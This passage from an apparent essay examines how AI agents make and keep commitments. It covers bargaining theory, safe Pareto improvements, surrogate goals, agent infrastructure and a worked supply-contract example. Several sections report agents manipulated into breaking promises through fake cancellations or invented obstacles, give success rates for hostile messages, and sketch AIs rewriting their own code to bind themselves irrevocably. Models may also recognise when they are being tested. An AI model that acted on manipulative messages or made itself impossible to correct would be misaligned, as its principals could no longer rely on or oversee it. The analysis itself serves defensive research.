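A note reminding the agent to whom it owed each promise also caused errors in three of the smaller models. The note still listed the promise as open after Alice had cancelled, so the models carried it out. Letting the agents keep their own ledger, with the status of each promise, cut these errors to between 0% and 6% in every model that had the ledger except Llama. But without the policy, the agents also recorded invalid cancellations as releases in 42% to 85% of cases. The ledger and the policy together raised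 GPT-6 Luna's accuracy to 83%, compared with 49% for the policy alone, but the two weakest models stayed below 50%.

These were small favours between colleagues whose names the chat displayed correctly. Between firms, an attacker may pose as the buyer, so a release needs proof of who sent it. The part of the rule about the operator's policy also needs changing, because a supplier could otherwise write a policy that released its own agent from promises to the buyer. Both firms should agree beforehand on who may release what.

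A claim that circumstances have changed is an even easier way out of a promise. When a colleague said that the task had become impossible, four of the six models verified the claim in at most 35% of runs, and even GPT-6.1 Sol did so in only 65%. An agent that accepts such claims unchecked will break its commitments for anyone who makes up an obstacle, such as a closed port.

### Threats, and commitments nobody can stop

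Some commitments do harm because the agent keeps them. Hammond and colleagues call the ability to commit "dual-use" and give the example of ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand money. Victims have little reason to pay if they doubt they will get their files back. If an AI agent could bind the criminals to restore the files, more victims would pay, and the crime would become more profitable. It is hard to build commitment devices that only well-meaning people can use, because even in this case the device enforces an honest promise.

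Their most extreme case is Perimeter, also known as "Dead Hand", which the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. It was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if the country's leaders were incapacitated, so that an enemy couldn't escape retaliation by killing them first. Hammond and colleagues describe the system as automatic and largely irrevocable, with little chance to override it once triggered. If a false alarm had a 1% chance of setting off such a system each year, the chance of a mistaken launch over 40 years would be about 33%.

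A person who can call off retaliation could catch a false alarm, but would also give the enemy reason to hope that nobody will retaliate. This trade-off gives states and firms a motive to hand such decisions to machines. A human veto also doesn't always prevent mistakes. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. The operators had one minute to override the system, but they trusted it.

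Rigid generosity can also be costly. Hammond and colleagues mention the restaurant chain Red Lobster, whose standing "Endless Shrimp" offer some have blamed for its bankruptcy. Customers could adapt to the offer, which stayed the same.

### Racing to be bound first

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, because only the other driver can now prevent a crash. The payoffs below come from *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026). To make them concrete, suppose two firms plan to open shops in the same small town. Building a large shop corresponds to driving straight, and building a small one corresponds to swerving.

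| | Second firm dares (large) | Second firm swerves (small) |
|---|---|---|
| **First firm dares (large)** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| **First firm swerves (small)** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

A firm that signs a building contract it can't cancel and shows it to its rival gets 5 points. The rival must then choose between a small shop, which gives it 1 point, and a large one, which gives it −9. Each firm therefore wants to sign first.

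The danger comes from the delay before a firm learns that its rival has signed. Suppose each firm thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival has already signed. If it signs, it expects 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 9 = 3.6 points. If it waits and builds small, it expects 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. Both firms make the same calculation, both sign, and both lose 9 points. Signing looks better whenever a firm thinks the chance that its rival has signed is below one in six.

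Kokotajlo (2019) named this pattern in *The Commitment Races problem*. He argues that agents who look only at the future consequences of their actions are under pressure to bind themselves early, when they know least about each other. Such agents also give in to whoever committed first, because by then giving in has better consequences than resisting.

An obvious defence is to resolve never to reward a firm that rushed, but two agents may apply different standards. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each bind themselves to punish bullying heavily, but they use different rules for what counts as a fair share. When they meet years later, each treats the other's reasonable demand as bullying, and they go to war. He answers the objection that costly fights are rare among people by saying that an AI could bind itself permanently by altering its own code. He says he isn't certain that the problem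 is a big one, and nobody has yet observed such a race between real AI systems.

An AI that makes its commitment revocable can be exploited. In *CLR's safe Pareto improvements research agenda* (2026), the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies conflict between AIs, considers two AIs that each lock in a demand for 60% of some resource before seeing what the other has done. Each could instead promise to back down if the demands clash, but an AI that knows its rival will back down can demand as much as it likes. In the town, a firm whose contract lapses whenever its rival also signs will end up with the small shop.

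### Commitments with conditions

An agent can do better if its commitment depends on what the other side has committed to. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) divides a negotiation into two periods. In the first, each agent may restrict how it will bargain later, gather information about the other, or prepare. The second begins when each agent knows which procedure the other has committed to, and those procedures then determine the outcome.

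During the first period, an agent can make a partial commitment, such as never to accept less than 50%, and settle the rest when it knows more. Its procedure can also depend on the other agent's. In DiGiovanni's example, Alice demands everything if she can prove that Bob's procedure would give in, and otherwise accepts no less than 50%. She no longer has to choose between making a rigid demand and surrendering to whoever moved first, but they still fight if Bob has locked in a demand for 70%.

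Penalties can also grow with the size of the clash. In a comment on *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, one reader imagines two sides that each insist on 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a point for every point its own share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%, so they waste 6% of the pie instead of all of it. The extra half point is meant to leave a side worse off for demanding too much.

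### Renegotiation

A renegotiation clause leaves both sides' demands in place and is meant to reduce the damage when they clash. As the Center on Long-Term Risk describes it, each agent follows its original plan. If the plans lead to conflict and both agents have similar clauses, each proposes a less harmful outcome, and they adopt it if their proposals match. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) develops this idea for programs that read each other's code.

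A clause that only reduces the damage from a clash can encourage recklessness. If the two firms agreed to limit their losses from two large shops to 2 points each, and changed nothing else, opening a large shop would be the better choice whenever the chance that the rival opens one is below two in five, up from one in six without the limit. The Center on Long-Term Risk compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. It expects agents to accept such clauses only from partners who won't demand more because of them.

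### A safe Pareto improvement in numbers

A Pareto improvement makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. It is safe if this holds however the agents would have played the original game. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show how to construct a safe Pareto improvement for Chicken when the second firm has a third option, staying out of town. If it stays out, the first firm earns 8 points and the second earns 0. The second firm would never choose this by itself, since it always earns more with a small shop. But the 8 points exceed the 6 that two small shops earn together, so there is more to share.

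The firms sign a binding agreement. Each agent then writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, the agents reveal their papers at the same time, and the firms do what the agreement prescribes.

| The agents write | What the firms do | Payoffs without the agreement | Payoffs with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "dare" | Draw lots: both build large with probability 5/12, otherwise both build small | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
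| First "dare", second "swerve" | Second stays out, first pays it 3 | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First "swerve", second "dare" | Second stays out, first pays it 5 | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both "swerve" | Second stays out, first pays it 4 | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. Because the agreement changes every payoff by this same rule, daring is still the better choice only if the chance that the other side dares is below one in six, so the agents have no reason to become bolder. Neither firm does worse than before in any row.

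The firms could save trouble by agreeing on 4 points each, but a firm that expects to win the race and earn 5 would refuse. The agreement lets it keep that expectation, because the firms never have to settle who would have won, which they often can't agree on.

The method assumes that the agents will write on paper what they would have done in the town. Both firms must also be able to commit to the agreement, including the lottery that may ruin them. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) looks at improvements based on commitments that can be verified afterwards. Many agreements could improve on the same game, so the firms may disagree over which to use. Finally, they have to make the agreement early, since a firm that has already signed its building contract can't follow the table.

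### Redirecting a threat

A surrogate goal applies the same idea to extortion. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) gives an example in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob instructs his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, which costs her the same and is as likely to work. If Bob's agent refuses and she burns it, Bob loses nothing. Alice has to believe that the agent cares about the burned money, or she will go back to threatening to run the advertisements.

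The researchers used GPT-4 to generate such scenarios and kept 101 after filtering and correcting them by hand. They tested whether models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generations gave in to both kinds of threat equally often. Simply explaining the surrogate goal in the prompt worked much worse than fine-tuning the model or using three separate prompts to detect a threat to burn money, translate it into the ordinary threat, and answer the translation. The three-prompt method kept the model from noticing that the threat was harmless, and it had the fewest side effects on other tasks.

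In preliminary trials, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, so the researchers added instructions against this. These models are old, but the finding suggests testing whether an agent that negotiates for a firm would pay to stop a harmless act, such as a stranger baking pineapple pizzas. An agent that pays in such cases will attract more threats.

### Whether threats are harder to verify

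Better ways of verifying commitments would favour cooperation if promises were easier to verify than threats. They plausibly are, because a buyer who wants to rely on a supplier will gladly inspect its agent and may share the cost. The target of a threat gains nothing from proof that the threat is real, since that proof would force the target to give in.

DiGiovanni's model includes a tactic based on this reluctance. If Bob would lock in a high demand only to influence Alice, she can remove his reason for doing so by visibly closing the channel through which she would learn of it. This works only if Bob sees that the channel is closed before he commits. It is also risky, because Bob may close his channel too.

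A bigger problem for the claim is that a threat can work with less proof than a promise. In the trust game, the investor should invest only if the trustee is more likely than not to share. In Chicken, a driver should swerve if there is more than a one-in-six chance that the other is bound to go straight. If the crash cost 99 points instead of 9, a 2% chance would be enough. So refusing to look at the evidence protects a target less as the threatened harm grows.

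The person making the threat can often supply that evidence alone, by binding themselves in public. A device that does one terrible thing under one condition may also be easier to understand than an agent that has promised to be a good partner for five years. Targets sometimes want to see the evidence too, because the threat could be a bluff, and a ransomware victim has good reason to check that the criminals are bound to return the files.

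The claim is more convincing for methods that need both sides to take part, such as contracts or agents that inspect each other's code in a secure box. Hammond and colleagues also favour shared rules and unique identifiers for agents, which would make reputations possible. An extortionist could build a reputation too, but only by carrying out threats that failed, despite the harm to itself, and escaping punishment for them. DiGiovanni leaves open whether one agent can force another to verify the first agent's commitments. If it can, the target's reluctance to verify them won't protect it.

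## Whether multi-agent AI needs new machinery

Some devices that make promises binding are centuries old, such as deposits and courts. Others are new, such as a secure box in which copies of two agents inspect each other. Researchers disagree about how many new ones AI agents will need, partly because "new machinery" can mean four different things:

- **Theory.** Game theory may lack concepts for players that can copy themselves, read each other's code or change their own preferences.
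- **Training methods.** Developers may have to train agents in ways that lead them to cooperate with other agents.
- **Abilities.** Agents may need particular skills, such as judging whether a stranger can be trusted.
- **Infrastructure.** Agents may need shared systems that sit between them, such as identifiers or a standard way to sign agreements.

We can test all four by asking whether two robust agents, which remember their promises, mean to keep them and resist manipulation, could cooperate using only the tools that firms already have. If they couldn't, they need something new. Otherwise, the money is better spent on making real agents more robust.

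### New theory

In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Clifton (2020) argues that AI may change three things that theories of human cooperation take for granted: how well agents can commit, whether they can rewrite themselves or build successors, and how accurately they can model each other. Game theorists usually treat the players and their payoffs as given, but an agent that can rewrite itself can choose what kind of player to be. Before a negotiation, for example, it could make itself prefer no deal to a bad one, and the other side could do the same.

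Existing theory still explains a good deal. Clifton starts from three standard explanations of why rational states go to war: they can't commit to a settlement, they have private information, or they are fighting over something they can't divide. The third is weak because states can draw lots for something they can't divide. Suppose a territory is worth 100 to each of two countries, the first would win a war with probability 0.6, and fighting would cause each side losses worth 30. War then brings them 30 and 10 on average. If both trust a simulation of the war that gives the same odds, they can use those odds in a lottery for the territory, which brings them 60 and 40 on average. But the loser of the draw still has to give up the territory, so the problem of commitment remains.

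Much of the theory that Clifton called for has appeared since 2020, including work on simulating other players and on cooperating with similar agents. One of Clifton's questions is more about engineering than theory. For example, two robots might read each other's code before each presses a button to cooperate or defect. If neither can check that the code controls the other's arm, reading it doesn't prove which button the other will press.

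*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) gives the best argument that good intentions are not enough. In its example, two agents each supply half of a service, and the service is only as good as the worse half, on a scale from 0 to 7. People care only about the quality of the service. Each agent cares about that too, but also gets a bonus of 4 points if its own half is worse, or 2 points if the halves are equal.

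| Quality of the two halves | Quality of the service | First agent gets | Second agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 7 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| 6 and 7 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| 6 and 6 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 and 6 | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

When both agents offer equal quality, either one gains a point by going one step lower, as in the Traveler's Dilemma. The only equilibrium is 0 and 0, and ordinary learning methods lead there. If quality ran from 0 to 1,000 instead, an agent's payoff would always be within 4 points of the quality of the service, and the service would still end up worthless. So two agents that are almost perfectly aligned with people can produce the worst result.

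The result depends on the size of the steps. With a bonus below 2 points, an agent that went one step lower would lose more than it gained, and both agents could stay at 7. In practice, a supplier can often cut quality by very small amounts, so a small bonus may be enough to start the decline.

An old tool, the contract, also solves this problem. Suppose a contract requires the agent with the worse half to give the other 4 points. Dropping from 7 to 6 then brings an agent 6 points instead of 9, and choosing 7 is at least as good as any other choice whatever the partner does. The contract requires someone to measure each half separately. The example is therefore strong evidence against relying on well-meaning agents alone, but weaker evidence that new theory is needed.

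Conitzer and Oesterheld make a better case when they discuss copies. Suppose half of an agent's partners run a copy of it once before dealing with it, and the other half don't. When the agent has to make a decision, it can't tell whether it is the original, and it must estimate how likely it is that this partner never runs copies. Philosophers have debated an equivalent puzzle for decades, with some answering one half and others one third. Roughly, either answer leads to good decisions when combined with the matching theory of rational choice, but can lead to bad ones when combined with the wrong theory. People almost never face this question, but agents face it all the time if a firm tests them by running copies.

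### New training methods

A cooperative equilibrium is of little use if agents don't learn to play it. Conitzer and Oesterheld point to experiments in which standard learning methods end in mutual defection even though cooperative equilibria exist, both in repeated games and in games between programs that read each other's code. Oesterheld and colleagues also found mutual defection in games with similarity scores, and largely avoided it by first training each network to cooperate with copies of itself.

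Training also has limits that a better algorithm won't remove. A firm can train its own agent but not its partners' agents. Tewolde makes the same objection to instructing or fine-tuning agents to be moral. On an open platform, nobody can assume that every participant has received the same moral training, or that the training will hold up under strong pressure to earn more.

Some training methods also need access to the partner's parameters, as LOLA does when it predicts how the partner will learn. The partner would have to prove that the parameters it hands over are the ones it uses. Firms with trade secrets might leave that proof to a trusted intermediary. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) notes that the intermediary could take bribes to misreport the parameters, with little risk of getting caught. So a new training method may need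 new infrastructure before competing firms can use it.

### New infrastructure

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, compare AI agents with drivers. Driver training makes individual drivers better, but roads also need traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras. Similarly, developers can train agents to behave well, while other people build systems around them to shape how they interact. Chan and colleagues call these systems agent infrastructure and argue that they are necessary partly because developers may fail to make agents resistant to attack, so firms will want other assurances before handing agents valuable work.

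The table lists their nine proposals with the closest existing tool and its main weakness.

| Infrastructure | What it would do | Closest existing tool | Weakness of the existing tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity binding | Link an agent to a person or firm | Bank identity checks, website logins | No equivalent when two agents deal directly |
| Certification | Let others check claims about an agent | Audits of developers and cloud companies | Misses agents that users modify and run themselves |
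| Agent IDs | Identify one running copy of an agent | Login tokens, internet addresses | Can't follow an agent from one service to another |
| Agent channels | Separate agents' traffic from people's | Tests meant to tell people from machines | Unreliable |
| Oversight layers | Let somebody stop or correct an action | Features of some agent software | People ignore frequent warnings |
| Communication protocols | Let agents of different owners talk | Email, web protocols | Opening an account may need a person with a phone |
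| Commitment devices | Enforce agreements between agents | Legal contracts, escrow, smart contracts | Smart contracts can't see most real-world events |
| Incident reporting | Collect reports of harm, including from agents | Reward schemes for finding flaws, public databases | Designed for reports from people |
| Rollbacks | Undo an agent's action | Bank refunds, removal of online posts | Exist only in some fields |

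Identity binding matters most for commitments, because somebody has to be liable for what an agent promises. Chan and colleagues compare it with a licence plate, which lets the authorities find a driver without showing the driver's name to everyone on the road. A trusted intermediary could hold the name of whoever is liable for an agent and release it only when needed, for example for a lawsuit.

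Binding also makes it harder for one person to pose as many. Chan and colleagues mention a man who took millions of dollars from Spotify by generating music, uploading it and streaming it through fake accounts. A reputation system for agents would be vulnerable to the same trick, because a supplier could create a thousand fake buyers to praise its agent.

Certification could easily go wrong. TRUSTe (later TrustARC) certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. Chan and colleagues cite research finding that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones. Dishonest sites had more need of a seal and could get one without changing anything. A certificate that an agent keeps its promises would also attract dishonest customers unless the certifier tested the agents and lost something when it was wrong. It is also unclear what the certifier could honestly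 claim, since nobody can yet put a useful upper limit on how often an agent will break a rule.

Agents don't always need their own version of an existing tool. Chan and colleagues note that one agent can write a smart contract that pays another under certain conditions, and the second can read and check it, just as two people could. But smart contracts have limited access to information about the outside world. A contract can release a payment when another payment arrives, but it can't release one based on whether a building has the right windows unless someone supplies that information reliably.

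Google's A2A protocol, introduced in 2025, is the clearest example of new infrastructure that firms have started to adopt. It lets agents from different organisations send each other messages and tasks over HTTP. Google worked on it with several large enterprises, because a protocol is useful only if the other side uses it too. The list of partners shows which firms support A2A, but not how many agreements their agents make with it. A shared way to send messages also doesn't make them binding, so an agent that announces a delivery over A2A has only promised it.

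The order in which firms build these systems matters, because some are useful to a single adopter. A firm that can stop or undo its own agent's actions benefits at once, even if no other firm does the same. Agent IDs are useful only when others recognise them. Commitment devices are most useful once agents can negotiate and carry out complicated agreements.

### A warning from blockchain markets

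Markets run by software already use automatic commitment devices, with real money at stake. Sun and colleagues describe a problem that arose in these markets. On a blockchain, traders submit orders as small programs, and a participant called a block producer decides which orders to include and in what sequence. This makes the block producer a mediator who can profit from seeing the orders first.

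Suppose an agent submits an order that will push the price of an asset from $100 to $105. The block producer buys at $100, lets the order through, and sells at $105. Every program ran exactly as written, yet the agent paid more than it needed to. An auctioneer can cheat in a similar way when the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If the bids are $100 and $70, the winner should pay $70, but an auctioneer who can see both bids can add a fake one of $99, so the winner pays $99.

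A commitment device can therefore enforce every promise it receives and still let its operator take most of the gains. The parties can also cheat by feeding the device false information or by flooding the network so that a rival's commitment never reaches the device. Sun and colleagues cite an experiment with learning agents in which one agent learned to propose contracts that gave it almost the entire gain from cooperation.

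Sun and colleagues distinguish two ways to ensure that such a device runs correctly. One is a mathematical proof that it did. In 2023, such proofs worked for neural networks about the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, but made them 10 to 20 times slower. The other is to monitor the device and punish cheating afterwards. Most systems relied on this method, which adds much less overhead, but it fails when a rare opportunity to cheat is worth far more than the usual penalty. For example, the risk of losing a $1 million deposit doesn't stop someone who can make $20 million by cheating. Sun and colleagues report an incident in which someone exploited such a mismatch and caused a loss of that size.

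They conclude that researchers should test cooperative AI on blockchains, where agents face real attackers and real incentives. Several of them work for blockchain organisations or an investor in the field, so their recommendation deserves some caution. Their warning is easier to believe because it goes against their interests. It also applies to CoopEval, where enforcement never failed.

The losses are less worrying for firms that know each other, because a firm can sue a named intermediary that cheats it. A trader cheated by an anonymous block producer usually can't sue, and may have no contract with it.

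### Measuring the agents

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* argues that more Prisoner's Dilemma experiments would reveal little about how advanced agents will behave. The games are too simple, and models have probably seen them in training. Small changes in wording can change the result, and a model may recognise that it is being tested. A model may also cooperate only because it is bad at pursuing its own goal, and so become less cooperative as it improves.

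The proposal is to measure individual properties of agents and to work out separately how each property affects what happens when agents meet. Three of the properties on its list are close to the concerns of a long-term partner:

- **Credibility** is whether an agent can convince others that it will do as it says, for example by giving up options.
- **Trustworthiness** is whether it keeps its commitments even at a cost, and avoids making any that it may be unable to keep.
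- **Exploitability** is how easily other agents can take advantage of it.

An agent could be good at one of these and poor at the others. A swindler is credible without being trustworthy, and an honest agent may be unable to prove its honesty. A buyer would want to know whether a supplier's agent is trustworthy and credible, and how easily a third party could exploit it.

The foundation came out of the paper by Dafoe and colleagues, which led to $15 million in funding for work on cooperation. It accepts that agents will also need outside infrastructure. It acknowledges that the results may depend heavily on how researchers define the properties, and suggests using simulated games to check whether agents with given properties behave as predicted. That is a sensible use for the games. If a test rated one model trustworthy and another untrustworthy, but both broke the same number of promises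 in a game, the test would be measuring something other than trustworthiness.

Measuring agents doesn't rule out new devices, and it is the only one of these proposals that directly addresses robustness. But properties measured one at a time may not add up. Shi and colleagues found large differences between games, which a single trustworthiness score would hide. To be useful, a measurement would have to be reported with its conditions, such as how long the agent worked, what pressure it was under and which models it dealt with.

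### The case for using what exists

A sceptic can argue that firms already have contracts, escrow, auditors and security engineers, which don't depend on whether a person or a program signs the agreement. A court can order a firm to pay damages whoever negotiated the deal. All four devices in CoopEval also predate AI agents, and three of them raised cooperation a great deal without any change to the models. Some of the weaker models had trouble using the devices, so better agents should get more out of them.

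Routine engineering can also prevent some common failures, for example by copying promises back into an agent's record after each summary or having a calendar program start the agent.

Burgess (2026), in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*, comes closest to this position in print. He argues that a theory of cooperation between independent machines already exists in Promise Theory, which dates from 2004 and grew out of CFEngine, software that has managed computers in data centres since the 1990s. Its main rule is "No agent may promise anything on behalf of any agent but itself." For example, a supplier's agent can promise to have the goods ready by Tuesday and to call another haulier if the first doesn't come, but it can't promise that the haulier will arrive on time.

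In Burgess's account, a promise has an effect only to the extent that the receiver accepts it. If a supplier offers 1,000 parts a month and the buyer accepts 800, they have an agreement about 800. The receiver therefore has the final say, but also carries the risk. A buyer left without parts should blame its own planning, because it could have found a second supplier.

This is good advice for a buyer, but the buyer still has to know how often a given supplier will fail before deciding whether a second one is worth paying for. A second supplier also helps much less if its agent runs on the same model as the first supplier's. And a rule that always held the receiver responsible would give a careless supplier little reason to improve, which is why contracts usually make the party that breaks them pay.

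A related argument is that agents trained to be capable and honest need no special training in cooperation. On this view, they can read everything people have written about contracts and negotiation, they can see that conflict is wasteful, and they will do what their principals would want.

There are two good replies. First, honest agents with different principals can still get stuck, as the two halves of the service did, unless somebody has set up a contract. Second, agents may take on binding commitments, or developers may settle on designs that others can't inspect, before the agents are capable enough to see the danger. A later, wiser agent could then be bound by a bad promise that it can't revoke.

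Repetition, the most familiar existing tool, may also be more fragile than it looks. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a model of a social network in which players hear about a defection from their neighbours and then punish it. As conditions gradually worsened, the network went suddenly from everyone cooperating to nobody cooperating. A market of agents could likewise seem healthy until shortly before it failed.

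### One supply agreement

One example shows how far existing tools go. A manufacturer's agent orders a year's supply of parts from a supplier's agent, in twelve monthly deliveries. Each delivery is priced at $100,000 and costs the supplier $80,000. The supplier's agent also receives drawings of an unreleased product so that it can make the right parts, and it promises to keep them secret. The table shows what each need in this deal requires.

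| Need | Existing tool | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness | Escrow, damages | A leak that nobody would discover |
| Ability | Order database, calendar program, trial orders | Events that nobody foresaw |
| Resistance to manipulation | Limited permissions, confirmation by phone | What the agent knows, it can reveal |
| Verification | Counting and testing the parts, audits | Whether the drawings stayed secret |
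| Recourse | Courts, insurance | Nothing can undo a leak |

**Willingness.** Suppose the manufacturer pays each month in advance. If the supplier takes the money and delivers nothing, it saves $80,000 but loses $20,000 in profit for each remaining month. Cheating in the first month would lose it $220,000 in later profits, so it delivers. From the ninth month on, at most three months remain, so cheating is more profitable. The manufacturer can foresee this, so the arrangement unravels from the end, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a known last round.

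Existing tools prevent this. With escrow, the manufacturer pays a third party, who passes the money on only when the parts arrive, so the supplier earns nothing by failing to deliver. If another customer offers $130,000 for the same batch, the supplier still gains $30,000 by breaking the agreement, so the contract should also set damages above $30,000.

**Ability.** The supplier's agent has to remember the deliveries and avoid promising parts that the factory can't make. An ordinary order system can handle both, by recording the deliveries and refusing any order above the factory's capacity. The gap appears when something unexpected happens. If a port closes in the seventh month, the agents have to agree on a substitute route, and the firms can't test in advance how well they will do it. For now the firms can have people take over, which takes a few hours on the phone. That may be acceptable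 once a year but not every day, so the gap grows with the number of agreements.

**Resistance to manipulation.** Suppose an attacker sends the supplier's agent one hostile message a week for a year, and the attempts are independent. If each message has a 0.5% chance of working, the rate for the most resistant model in the public competition, there is a 23% chance that at least one works. At the 8.5% rate for the least resistant model, the chance is 99%. The supplier can limit the damage without a better model by preventing the agent from changing the delivery address or the bank account, and by having an employee phone a known number before anyone changes either. An attacker who takes over the agent then can't redirect the parts or the money.

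The drawings are different, because the agent needs them to do its job and can reveal them in an ordinary message. The supplier can give it only the drawings for the current part and have a program scan its outgoing messages, but these measures leave some risk that only a more robust agent can remove.

**Verification.** Promises with visible results are easier to check. The manufacturer can see whether the parts arrived and measure a sample to see whether they fit, without understanding the supplier's agent. It can't see whether its drawings have reached a competitor. It can demand an audit of the supplier's records, which will catch careless mistakes but probably not a careful leak. Attestation could show which model runs on the supplier's machine, and a certificate could describe how that model behaved under attack. The certificate is the new part, and it would be worth paying for only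 if the certifier did better than TRUSTe.

The two firms don't need a worldwide system of agent IDs. They know each other, so they can exchange digital keys when they sign the contract, and each can then check that a message comes from the other.

**Recourse.** If a delivery fails, the manufacturer can claim damages from the supplier. The contract should settle who pays when an outsider has hijacked one of the agents. Chan and colleagues suggest a clause under which the firms reverse a payment if an independent third party finds that one agent manipulated the other. They warn that easy reversals could make firms careless about supervising their agents, so they suggest charging for reversals or leaving part of the loss with the firm. A leak of the drawings can't be reversed, and the damages might be more than the supplier can pay.

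So this agreement leaves two serious gaps, keeping the drawings secret and handling surprises. Both depend on what the supplier's agent does when nobody can specify or check its behavior in advance. A better commitment device would do little to close either gap.

The case for new infrastructure is strongest when the manufacturer's agent buys from 500 suppliers it has never dealt with, in orders of $200 each. The case rests as much on the cost of the old tools as on their limits, since orders that small don't justify paying a lawyer, visiting a factory or phoning to confirm a change of address. The suppliers may be firms on the other side of the world, or one swindler using 500 names. The agent would need to know who is accountable for each seller, and it would need a cheap way to hold the payment until the parts arrive. Online marketplaces already provide both for their own members, but an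 agent that buys across many marketplaces needs an identity and a record that it can check everywhere.
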